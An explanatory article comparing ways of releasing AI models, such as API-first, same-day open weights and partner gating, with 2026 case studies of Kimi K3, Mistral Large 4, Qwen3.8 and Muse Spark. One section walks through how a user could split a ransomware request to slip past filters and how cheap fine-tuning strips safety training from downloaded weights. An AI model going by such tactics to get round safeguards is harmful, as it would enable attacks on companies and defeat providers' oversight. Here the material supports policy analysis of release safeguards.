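# API-First Release of Open-Weight AI Models, Compared with Partner Gating and Dual-Safeguard Release

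## What are the ways to release an AI model?

Releasing an AI model means letting people outside the company use it. The developer can run the model on its own computers and answer requests, or publish the files that make up the model, and it can offer either to everyone or only to organisations it has approved. Early AI researchers commonly published the models they trained. The best American models are now all closed, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software analyst firm RedMonk, while the strongest models with public files come mostly from China. In 2026 several developers do both in turn, opening an online service first and posting the files days or weeks later. The order matters because a developer can shut down its service but cannot take back files that others have downloaded.

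### Weights, APIs and licences

Training a language model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine what text the model writes in response to any text it receives. GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights, and Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model without asking its developer.

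The developer can instead sell the use of a model without giving customers its weights. An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to a model on the developer's or a host's servers and receive its output. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), but the provider keeps the altered weights.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from "open source", which software developers reserve for code whose licence places few demands on the user. Most developers who publish weights withhold their training data and code. Some also attach conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models.

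The licence sets out what a downloader may legally do. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, whereas Moonshot gave K3 a more restrictive licence than its predecessor K2. It is uncertain how binding such terms are because, as RedMonk points out, the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, a licence that rests on copyright would lose its legal basis. There is also no technical obstacle to ignoring the licence.

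People who are allowed to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at reduced numerical precision, or eleven at its original precision. The processors alone cost at least $200,000 in the first case and $300,000 in the second, before the cost of servers. Small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 can run on a personal computer. People who want to use a large model but lack the hardware can rent cloud machines or buy access from a company that hosts the model.

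### One request, followed through a service and a download

Developers can put safeguards in a model's weights or in the service around it. Built-in safeguards are refusals or gaps in knowledge that training produces. Service-layer safeguards are filters, monitoring and account bans that the provider applies on its servers.

Suppose a user asks a hosted service for a program that encrypts every file on a company's network, deletes the backups and displays a ransom demand. The request comes from an account, so the provider can identify the customer and limit how many requests they make. A filter scans the text and may block it. If the request gets through, the model will probably refuse, because its developer trained it on many examples of refusing such requests.

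The user may try again by splitting the request, asking in one conversation for a routine that encrypts a folder and in another for one that finds backup drives. Neither request looks alarming alone, and Bengio and colleagues list this tactic among the known ways to get around a model's refusals. But a second filter scans the model's output, and the provider's logs link both conversations to the same account. Staff can close the account and adjust the filters so that the tactic is less likely to work for the next person.

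Filters use extra computing power, and determined attackers get past them. Bengio and colleagues mention one crowd-sourced effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The provider still gets repeated chances to notice attacks and respond.

Suppose the same user downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private hardware. The developer can't read the logs or close the user's account, and no filter checks the requests or replies unless the user installs one. The model may well refuse the first request as before, because its safety training is built into the downloaded weights. But the user can then fine-tune the copy on examples in which the model complies, after which it will probably attempt the program on the first request. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites several experiments of this kind. In one, researchers undid the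 safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing; in another, roughly one hundred examples were enough. Toh and Jain are not neutral, since they argue for keeping the most capable weights private, but other researchers ran the experiments, and Bengio and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the wider literature.

Removing dangerous material before training holds up better than teaching a model to refuse, because fine-tuning has less knowledge to bring back out. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this prevents hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also hinder legitimate uses. It seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and would probably do little against the ransom program, whose parts are ordinary programming.

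A company that runs an open-weight model can build its own service layer around it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns businesses that they may need to add safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted models. Careful businesses will add them, but attackers will run the model without them.

### What a host can still do, and a publisher cannot

A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, throttle or cut off a customer, patch a safeguard for everyone at once, and withdraw the model. Toh and Jain observe that the developer loses each of these powers over a copy once someone downloads it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the developer and the distributing sites can stop further downloads but cannot revoke existing copies.

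When a platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub removes a model, casual users lose easy access to it, as Bengio and colleagues note, though a motivated person can still find a stored or reposted copy. The developer can also publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Some monitoring may still be possible where a commercial host serves the model, since the host knows which models its customers use and can cooperate with the developer. Neither takedowns nor this monitoring affect copies on private hardware.

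OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency gathering views on open weights that it and Microsoft had detected state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and had disrupted their operations. The company argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models without going through OpenAI. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it sells hosted access, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives.

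The same permanence benefits honest users. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a local copy stays the same version, does not depend on an outside party, and gives its user more privacy for sensitive data. If a laboratory builds its work on an API, the provider may change or retire the model.

Hosting is not fully reversible either. A provider that closes its API cannot take back outputs it has already sent, and a competitor may have used them to train its own model, a practice known as distillation. However, distillation requires many queries and a training run, while copying a file of released weights requires neither.

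### Four choices behind every release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a single scale with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) likewise treats the choice between open and closed as a false dichotomy, and subdivides the open end by which components the developer publishes.

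Release strategies are clearer to compare by four choices than by their place on a single scale: what the developer hands over (outputs, fine-tuning access or files), to whom, with which safeguards, and when. For example, a release can be both "staged", which describes its timing, and "downloadable", which describes what people receive. Solaiman also treats gating, the restriction of access to selected people, as a separate decision that can apply to a hosted model or a downloadable one.

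| Strategy | What people get | Who gets it | Safeguards | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day release | Weights, often with an API beside them | Anyone | Built-in ones on every copy; service-layer ones only where a host runs them | All at once |
| API-first release | Outputs first, weights later | Usually the public at both steps | Both kinds on the API; only built-in ones travel with the files | Two steps, often days or weeks apart |
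| Partner gating | Outputs or weights | Organisations that the developer or a government has approved | Vetting and contract terms, besides whatever protects the model | Before a wider release, or in place of one |
| Dual-safeguard release | One underlying model in two versions | The public gets the guarded version, vetted users the less restricted one | Two sets, one stricter | Together or one after the other |

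"Dual-safeguard release" is a descriptive label, not an established term. The last three strategies can all be forms of staged release, any release that widens access in steps. The API-only period of an API-first release lasts from when the developer opens the API until it publishes the weights.

Developers can combine these strategies in different orders. A developer could, for example, offer an API to approved partners, extend it to the public with stricter filters, and publish the weights a month later. It can pause or reverse either API step, but it cannot regain that control after publishing the weights.

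Leaks can also make a model's weights public before the developer planned. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release, as Solaiman recounts. Gated release carries a similar risk because any approved recipient can pass the files on. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after the company had limited access to approved researchers.

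### The precedents: GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020

Two decisions by OpenAI set the pattern for the later debate. The models involved were far weaker than those of 2026, but the arguments about release have changed less than the models.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) described GPT-2 and announced that the company would release only a much smaller version of the model. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as fake news or automated spam. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter.

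In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. It had first given the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) reported the release of the full 1.5-billion-weight version on 5 November. In the meantime, OpenAI had shared the larger versions with selected partners, so the release combined staging with partner gating.

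OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, one model size at a time. It could not take back a version once it was published, but it could still decide whether to release the next size up. In August, it said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan for the largest. An API-first developer instead releases a single model in stages, changing the form of access at each stage.

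Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. But a team at the Middlebury Institute, another partner, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and other developers released larger models before November.

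When OpenAI published the last version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In its longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it also cited the model's beneficial uses and what it had learned from its partnerships as reasons for confidence. It is hard to tell how much the staged release contributed. Misuse may have stayed low because of the delay, or because GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected the danger to grow as such models became more coherent.

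Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. Some held that OpenAI had no reason to withhold GPT-2 except publicity. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later judged that testing before the full release had exposed some of the model's capabilities and limitations, "but by no means all". It added that developers who choose the early recipients risk being accused of favouritism.

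With GPT-3, OpenAI dropped the plan to eventually publish the model. Fortune (2020) reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. Customers could use it only through OpenAI's servers. In its launch post of 11 June, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API: sales would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run models of that size, and the company could respond to misuse, whereas access to an open-source model "cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". OpenAI began with a private beta, reviewed each customer's application before it went live, and reserved the right to end access. In September it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

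After two years of offering access through its API, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. Although this is the company's assessment of its own policy, it is also the main argument for hosting a model for any length of time before releasing its weights, since real customers try things that testers don't. OpenAI also had a commercial motive from the start. Tech Brew's *OpenAI is rethinking its open-weights strategy* discusses the retreat from openness alongside the company's move to a partly for-profit structure and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss, in August 2025.

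## How does an API-first, weights-later release proceed?

When Moonshot and the French company Mistral opened the APIs of their largest models of 2026, they promised to publish the weights by a deadline, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-3. During the API-only period, the developer sells access and may keep training the model while outsiders test it. It then posts the weights with a licence and a model card, a page that describes the model and explains how to run it. A technical report on how the developer built and tested the model may appear the same day or later.

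The table gives the dates of three such releases. It also includes DeepSeek's V4 Preview, whose weights and API came out together.

| Model | API opens | Deadline for the weights | Weights appear | API-only period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | End of October | 29 October 2026 | 23 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 23 October 2026 | 4 November | 4 November 2026 | 12 days |
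| DeepSeek V4 Preview | April 2026 | None | Same day as the API | 0 days |

The dates in news reports differ from these by a day or two. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) appeared on 5 November, but Moonshot had announced the weights on X on Wednesday 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* gave 27 October as the planned date for Large 4. Mistral's post about the weights is dated 29 October, according to the news site news.at, which adds that the company had promised them by the end of the month. Both companies therefore met their deadlines, though Moonshot did so on the last possible day each time.

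### Opening the API

On 16 July, Moonshot made K3 available through its website, apps and API. Kimi (2026), the launch post on the company's product site, gives the model's size and outlines its design. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights are in 896 blocks called experts, and it uses only 16 of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At first, customers could run K3 only at its highest "thinking effort", the setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Moonshot said lower settings would follow.

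According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Moonshot left out the number of weights active for each token, the training data and methods, and the licence. A company planning to run K3 itself could plan around the weights' release date and estimate how much storage to buy, but it could not yet work out how much computing each request would take or whether the licence would let it sell the service.

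Moonshot's promise to release the weights was at least specific and public. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026), a placeholder page on the site where Moonshot posts its models, showed a countdown to 27 July. With less than two days left, 230 users were waiting for the files. Moonshot could still have cancelled the release, with some damage to its reputation.

Mistral gave less detail in its developer documentation. The 6 October entry in its *Changelog* (2026) announces Large 4 in "public preview", at half price for two weeks, and adds only that "Open weights are coming soon." Journal du Net reported that Mistral would monitor use of the public API and automatically block malicious requests, especially those related to hacking. A second, private API let selected security companies and state bodies test the model's hacking abilities more deeply. Mistral thus combined an API-first public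 release with partner gating.

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. Moonshot opened its API on 23 October and, in a statement carried the next day by The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, promised the full weights by 4 November. It charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than for K3. It also offered Highspeed, a version that answers two to three times as fast and that The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) lists at twice the standard price. K3.1 Pro was off for business customers until an administrator enabled it, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

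### While only the API is open

Outsiders can measure a model's performance without the weights by sending test questions through the API and scoring the answers, as they would with a closed model. Moonshot's launch post for K3, for example, already included scores on two tests of office work from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

Most of the other K3 scores at launch came from Moonshot's own runs, and they depend partly on the software around the model. On the programming test DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's coding tool and 67.3 with the tool that the test's official leaderboard uses. The close match makes that score more credible, but few of the launch results had a second measurement. When K3.1 Pro came out, news.at pointed out that all the results were Moonshot's and that nobody had independently verified them yet.

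More outside test results arrived during the 11 days when K3 was available only through its API, from 16 to 27 July, so people deciding whether to download the weights had considerably more evidence than the first API customers. The weights' model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, cites scores from Artificial Analysis and two test leaderboards as of 23 July. It also includes finance and law results from Vals AI, another testing company. When the weights came out, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported an independent British test in which K3's hacking abilities lagged far behind those of the leading closed models.

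A few of K3's scores changed between the launch post and the model card. Its score rose from 73.2 to 76.5 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, and from 52.9 to 54.3 on JobBench. Its rating on one of the Artificial Analysis tests rose from 1668 to 1686, but that rating is relative and changes whenever other models' results change. Moonshot may have altered K3 in the meantime, or it may have rerun some tests. Most of the other figures are identical in both documents, but Moonshot could have copied them across, so they don't show that the model stayed the same. Published scores can't establish whether the API and the released files use the same checkpoint (the state of a model at one point in its training).

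The released weights of Large 4 differ from the model first offered in the API preview. Mistral continued training for three weeks after the preview opened, according to its announcement of the weights, which Releasebot's *Mistral Release Notes* (2026) reproduce. Outside scores from early October therefore come from an earlier checkpoint than the one people can download.

Businesses that had built software on the preview API may also have had to change their code. During the preview, customers could turn off the model's reasoning to get faster and cheaper answers. Mistral removed that option on 28 October, the day before it released the weights. The API then returned an error for requests that tried to turn reasoning off, and it defaulted to the highest of three reasoning levels.

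### What arrives with the weights

On 27 July, Moonshot posted the K3 files, which take up 1.56 terabytes according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The model card gave the previously missing number of active weights, 104 billion per token. Moonshot released the licence with the files and also published the technical report it had promised at launch.

The weights are of little use without software that can run them efficiently, and K3's unusual design made efficiency harder to achieve than normal. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, lists three pieces of infrastructure that Moonshot released on the same day. FlashKDA is fast code for the model's new attention mechanism, the part that relates each token to earlier ones. MoonEP passes data between chips that hold different experts, and AgentEnv helps developers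 run many AI agents. Moonshot had also written code for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, and planned to release it with the weights.

The vLLM code deals with prefix caching, which lets a server save its work on shared text and reuse it, for example when a programmer asks ten questions about the same body of code. K3's attention mechanism doesn't fit the usual way of doing this. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million input tokens when it can reuse saved work and $3 when it can't, and reports that it can do so for more than 90% of input tokens in programming work. At exactly 90%, the average price is 0.9 × $0.30 + 0.1 × $3.00 = $0.57 per million input tokens. A competing host with the same weights but no caching would have to process all the input afresh and would struggle to match that price.

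Hosts also need instructions for running the model. Moonshot trained K3 to use its earlier reasoning throughout a conversation, and warned at launch that the output may become highly unstable if software doesn't pass that reasoning back to the model. The model card includes sample code that does this. A host that misses this step could serve a noticeably worse model from the same files.

Moonshot did not reveal what data it had trained K3 on, even in the report and the model card. NVIDIA, which hosts K3, notes that the card does not disclose the datasets or how Moonshot collected and labelled them. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce K3 from what Moonshot has published.

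K3.1 Pro needed less new material. It has the same total size as K3 and about the same number of active weights, so hosts could probably reuse much of their July setup. Its API-only period was still a day longer. TechNode reports that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, announced support for K3.1 Pro on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems, which matters to organisations that cannot buy Nvidia's chips. TechNode's short account mentions no technical report. Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data from the model's training to limit misuse, so the downloadable model lacks some ability it might otherwise have had.

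Mistral's release on 29 October was wide but incomplete. Users could download Large 4 from Hugging Face and run it with vLLM or SGLang, a similar program. Nvidia offered a ready-made package for running the model and a library for customising it. Those who didn't want to run it themselves could use Mistral's API, now at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, or buy access through Microsoft and other companies. News.at reports that, according to the model card, Large 4 has about one trillion weights, with about 52 billion active per token. Journal du Net had reported 49 billion active weights when the preview opened.

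Mistral had not yet published the full technical report, which it said was "coming soon". Anyone could now test the model on their own machines, but they had to rely on the model card and Mistral's announcement to learn how it had been trained and evaluated. news.at also found nothing in the company's documents on how Large 4 is classified under the EU's AI Act. K3's report and weights came out on the same day, so outsiders could check one against the other from the start.

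### Publishing everything on the same day

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published the weights of V4 Preview on the same day in April 2026 that it opened the API. Other companies could host the model immediately, and researchers could run it outside DeepSeek's servers, without any filters applied there. Nobody had to wonder whether the published weights matched a model that customers had already been using for weeks.

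A developer that releases the weights on the same day as the API can't learn from public use before publishing them. If customers had found a serious fault in V4 Preview during its first week, DeepSeek could no longer have withheld the weights. Moonshot had 11 days in which it could have cancelled publication of K3's weights after a similar discovery. Moonshot and Mistral met all their deadlines, so these releases include no example of a developer doing so.

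A model released as a "preview" may or may not have downloadable weights. DeepSeek's preview came with weights, while Mistral's was initially available only through an API. Mistral does not always release models API-first. Its changelog for 28 April lists the smaller Mistral Medium 3.5 as released with open weights from the start, less than six months before the company chose an API-first release for Large 4.

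### What hardware the files need

A model's memory needs depend mainly on its number of weights and the precision of each one. K3 stores its weights in a format called MXFP4, which uses about four bits, or half a byte, per weight. At that size, its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. The format also stores scaling factors, and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision, which would explain why the files are somewhat larger, at 1.56 terabytes. At 16 bits per weight, a common format for language models, K3 would need 5.6 terabytes.

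The mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not these memory needs. K3 uses less than 4% of its weights for any one token, but the next token may need different experts, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory.

Nvidia's H100, the chip in the hardware estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, has 80 gigabytes of memory. K3 takes up 1,560 gigabytes, so holding it would require at least 20 H100s (1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5), not counting the memory needed for the text that users send. Based on the prices Solaiman and colleagues gave for Llama's hardware, each chip costs about $25,000, so 20 would cost about $500,000. Newer chips have more memory. Eight Nvidia B300s have over two terabytes in total, and Dell's catalogue on Hugging Face lists a server with B300s as compatible with K3.

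Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (chips specialised for AI work) with very fast connections between them, far more than the minimum. When the experts are spread over many chips, each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold the experts it needs, and slow connections would leave chips idle. This matters most to a company that serves many customers at once. At the same $25,000 per chip, 64 chips would cost $1.6 million, which is probably too low an estimate for the newest hardware.

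Large 4 is easier to run, though still far too large for a home computer. It needs about one terabyte at one byte per weight, or about 500 gigabytes at half a byte. Journal du Net reported that Mistral planned compressed versions at both levels, to run on four to eight Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. All the examples in the published model card use eight chips, according to news.at. A university department or a medium-sized company could plausibly own such a machine.

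Fine-tuning a model can take much more memory than running it. A common method of fine-tuning all the weights needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it has to track how each one is changing. For K3, that would be roughly 45 terabytes, or the memory of 560 H100s. Some methods need much less because they leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones. Someone who wants to weaken K3's refusals would probably use one of these, and the hardware for running the model might then be nearly enough.

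### Who gains independence on the first day

Cloud companies are the first to benefit when the weights are released. On 27 July, the day K3's weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different hosts. Moonshot had helped make this possible by working with hosting companies and the maintainers of open-source software during the API-only period. Most of the seven charged the same as Moonshot, so customers at first gained a choice of supplier but saved little or nothing.

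That choice protects customers if Moonshot raises its prices, withdraws K3 or closes their accounts, though they still depend on whichever host they choose.

An organisation that installs K3 on rented machines gains more independence, but the machines' owner can still end the rental. Only an organisation with its own hardware can run K3 without an outside company's continuing permission. On the day of publication, the organisations with enough hardware are mostly large companies, governments and well-funded laboratories, along with any criminal group that can pay for the equipment. A person with a laptop and a large enough disk can download the files, but will still have to use K3 on someone else's machines.

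## Why do labs delay the weights?

DeepSeek opened an API and published the weights on the same day, so a lab doesn't have to wait. Moonshot and Mistral waited between 11 and 23 days. A lab might wait because it wants to be the only seller for a while, is short of computing capacity, is still training the model, or is testing whether the weights are safe to publish, or because other people's software can't run the model yet. The best-documented reason is software support for Kimi K3 and unfinished training for Mistral Large 4. There is much less evidence that either company waited for safety reasons.

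### Software and training that aren't ready

According to vLLM (2026), the developers of that open-source program proposed releasing K3's weights after its launch, and Moonshot agreed. A lab launching a large model is also finishing its API, documentation, evaluations and safety work, so the launch date tends to move. If the weights come out at the same time, outside developers have to meet the same moving deadline. A delay lets the lab settle the final files first, and the vLLM developers can then test their program on the files that people will download.

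The hardest part was prefix caching, the reuse of saved work on shared text. Most language models keep a separate record of each token they have read, whereas K3's attention mechanism mostly keeps a running state that changes with every token. The server can therefore reuse work only up to a point where it saved the state. Each state is large, and saving one every few tokens would take too much memory, so vLLM had saved them thousands of tokens apart. If it saved a state every 4,000 tokens and two requests shared their first 3,900, the second request could reuse nothing. The developers rewrote the caching code so that it could also save and find states between those points.

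On 22 July, five days before the weights came out, the code for Nvidia's chips was still being tuned and an early version for AMD's was being checked. Moonshot and Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, had jointly approved a few partners to try running K3 in advance, so those partners probably already had the weights. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced that support went live with the weights on 27 July.

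The vLLM developers know why they asked for a gap, though they may not know all of Moonshot's reasons for agreeing. Their account fits Moonshot's earlier practice. The delay came with a model that was unusually hard to run. An earlier model had downloadable weights and vLLM support on its first day, according to AI/ML API's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, a guide from a company that sells access to models.

However, software explains only why Moonshot had to delay the weights. It could have kept the API closed as well and launched everything on 27 July. Instead, it opened the API first and gained 11 days of sales. Software is also a weaker explanation for the K3.1 Pro delay, since hosts could probably reuse much of their setup from July.

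Mistral delayed the weights because it was still training Large 4 when the API preview opened. It could have published the preview's weights and replaced them later, but hosts would have had to install the model twice, and the less finished version would have stayed in circulation permanently. There is no comparable evidence that Moonshot was still training K3 after its launch.

### A period as the only seller

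While K3 was available only through the API, customers had to go through Moonshot, and more wanted it than the company could serve. On 19 July, three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions. Reuters' *Moonshot AI pauses Kimi subscriptions amid surging demand, IPO push* reports that requests had far exceeded Moonshot's forecasts over the previous 48 hours and were close to the limit of its computing clusters. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot said it would reopen subscriptions in batches as it added capacity.

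This shortage is at least as good a reason to publish early as it is to delay. A developer with full servers can't profit from being the model's only seller, because the customers it turns away may go to a rival model. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, makes a similar point in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model on chips they have already bought, and the model spreads further than its developer's own hardware would allow. Chan thinks US limits on chip exports make releasing the weights more attractive to Chinese labs.

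The timing also makes the shortage a less likely explanation. Moonshot had announced the 27 July deadline before demand exceeded its forecasts, and it did not bring the date forward afterwards, perhaps because the software wasn't ready. A lab that expects to run short might still prefer to be the only seller for a while, since it can maintain its price and use the income to rent more machines. Reuters reported that Moonshot was also trying to raise up to $2 billion and preparing for a possible stock market listing in Hong Kong. Strong early sales would help with both, but so would wide use of the published model.

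Mistral's prices are similarly ambiguous. The company cut its list price for Large 4 between the preview and the release of the weights, perhaps because it was about to face competing hosts. But it may also have been responding to Moonshot, which launched K3.1 Pro in the same weeks, or have found cheaper ways to run its model. Mistral had sold the preview at half price for the first two weeks, which suggests it cared more about attracting users than about earning as much as possible while it was the only seller.

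A lab can also become the sole seller again by releasing a new version and delaying its weights. Other hosts could offer K3 from July, but they had to wait 12 days for K3.1 Pro in the autumn. If a lab does this every few months, it is the only seller of its newest model for part of each cycle, even though it eventually publishes the weights of every version.

### Licence terms that outlast the delay

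Moonshot also protects its sales after publication, through the licence. Its K2 licence of July 2025 added only one condition to a standard permissive licence, requiring the largest commercial users to display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, Willison reports, a company with a "Model as a Service" business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months. The limit applies to their total revenue, so a large cloud company exceeds it before selling any access to K3.

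The Indian Express reports that the licence defines such a business as one that lets third parties run or fine-tune a model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A cloud company that sells K3 through an API fits this definition, but a software firm that builds K3 into a tool for searching legal documents does not, nor does a service that only passes requests to other hosts. A hospital that runs K3 only for its own staff is exempt, as are customers of Moonshot-certified hosts. Separately, any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3", subject to the same exemptions.

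Mistral's licence for Large 4 also restricts the resale of hosted access.

Clauses like these reduce what a lab loses by publishing the weights. Few users can afford to run a model of K3's size themselves, so Moonshot's main competitors for sales of K3 are other hosts. The larger ones need its consent, which it can refuse or give in return for payment. This may partly explain why it could accept an API-only period of just 11 days. Most of the hosts that offered K3 on 27 July charged the same as Moonshot, which would make sense if they had agreed to share their revenue with it, but they may have copied its price.

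The clause can be enforced only if the licence can, and the law on copyright in weights is unsettled. Still, an established cloud company has more to lose from a lawsuit than an anonymous downloader does, so the restriction will probably protect Moonshot's sales better than it prevents misuse.

### Late and partial weights: Qwen 3.8 and Muse Spark

Some labs hold back part of what they sell even after they release the weights. On 19 July, Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models, put a preview of the 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen3.8-Max on its own platforms. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* describes the preview as paid but heavily discounted. When the full hosted version followed at the start of August, Quartz (2026) reported that Alibaba planned to release the weights the next week.

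Alibaba published the weights on 12 August, 24 days after the preview, according to the news list kept by its model team, Qwen. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that they were the first downloadable weights from the Max line, which Alibaba had kept closed since January 2025. But Qwen's model card shows that the downloadable version does less than the hosted model.

| | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max | Downloadable Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion weights) |
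|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, images and video | Text only |
| Reasoning before each answer | Customers can turn it off | Always on |
| Context (how much text it can take in at once) | 1 million tokens by default | 262,144 tokens, which users can extend to about 1 million |
| Alibaba's built-in tools | Included | Not included |

In the model card, Qwen says the hosted version has "more features" and recommends it for easier integration. It gives no safety reason for leaving out image input. The simplest explanation is commercial, since customers who want the complete product still have to buy it from Alibaba. The licence has the same effect, because hosting companies and sellers of coding assistants with more than $50 million in annual revenue need separate permission. Two days later, Alibaba published the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, with all its capabilities and under the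 more permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

These missing features may never be released, unlike weights that are delayed by a few weeks. For someone who wants to analyse medical images on private hardware, the large Qwen3.8 is still effectively a closed model.

Meta took longer to publish weights from its Muse Spark line, and those weights came from a later model. It launched the original Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as a closed model, with API access only for selected users. Fortune (2026) called the model even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

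Meta had a safety reason to be careful. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* judged that the model's chemical and biological abilities probably reached the company's "high risk" category before safeguards. The safeguards Meta listed at launch were training-data filtering, safety training, and guardrails in the surrounding system. A release of the weights would not have included those guardrails.

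In August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. Meta had distilled it from the larger, closed Muse Spark, according to Fortune (2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported a promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 itself "in the next few weeks". Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, on 15 October, more than nine weeks later. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) explains that Meta built it from version 1.2 and gave it further safety training for use outside the company's own controls. People who download Muse Spark Open therefore get a successor to the model Meta launched in April, with different training.

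By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it keeps closed. Alexandr Wang of Meta said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Opening a model only once there is a better one to sell also makes commercial sense, and the order of Meta's releases is consistent with either motive.

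### A test for a safety delay

The dates alone can't show why a lab delayed the weights, so it helps to check whether the lab named in advance a finding that would stop publication, such as the model carrying out a specified cyberattack without human help. If no result could change the plan, the lab may still learn something useful from its tests, but it isn't waiting to find out whether to publish. The lab has to name the condition before it sees the results because afterwards it can describe almost any result as acceptable.

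Moonshot's public promises do not pass this test. The countdown page on Hugging Face gave a date, a list of features and an offer to email people when the files appeared. In its launch post, quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Moonshot wrote that the full weights "will be released by July 27, 2026". Neither promise included a safety condition, and Moonshot again promised a date for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot did take a precaution by removing cybersecurity data from that model's training, but a lab can do that without selling API access for 12 days before publishing the weights.

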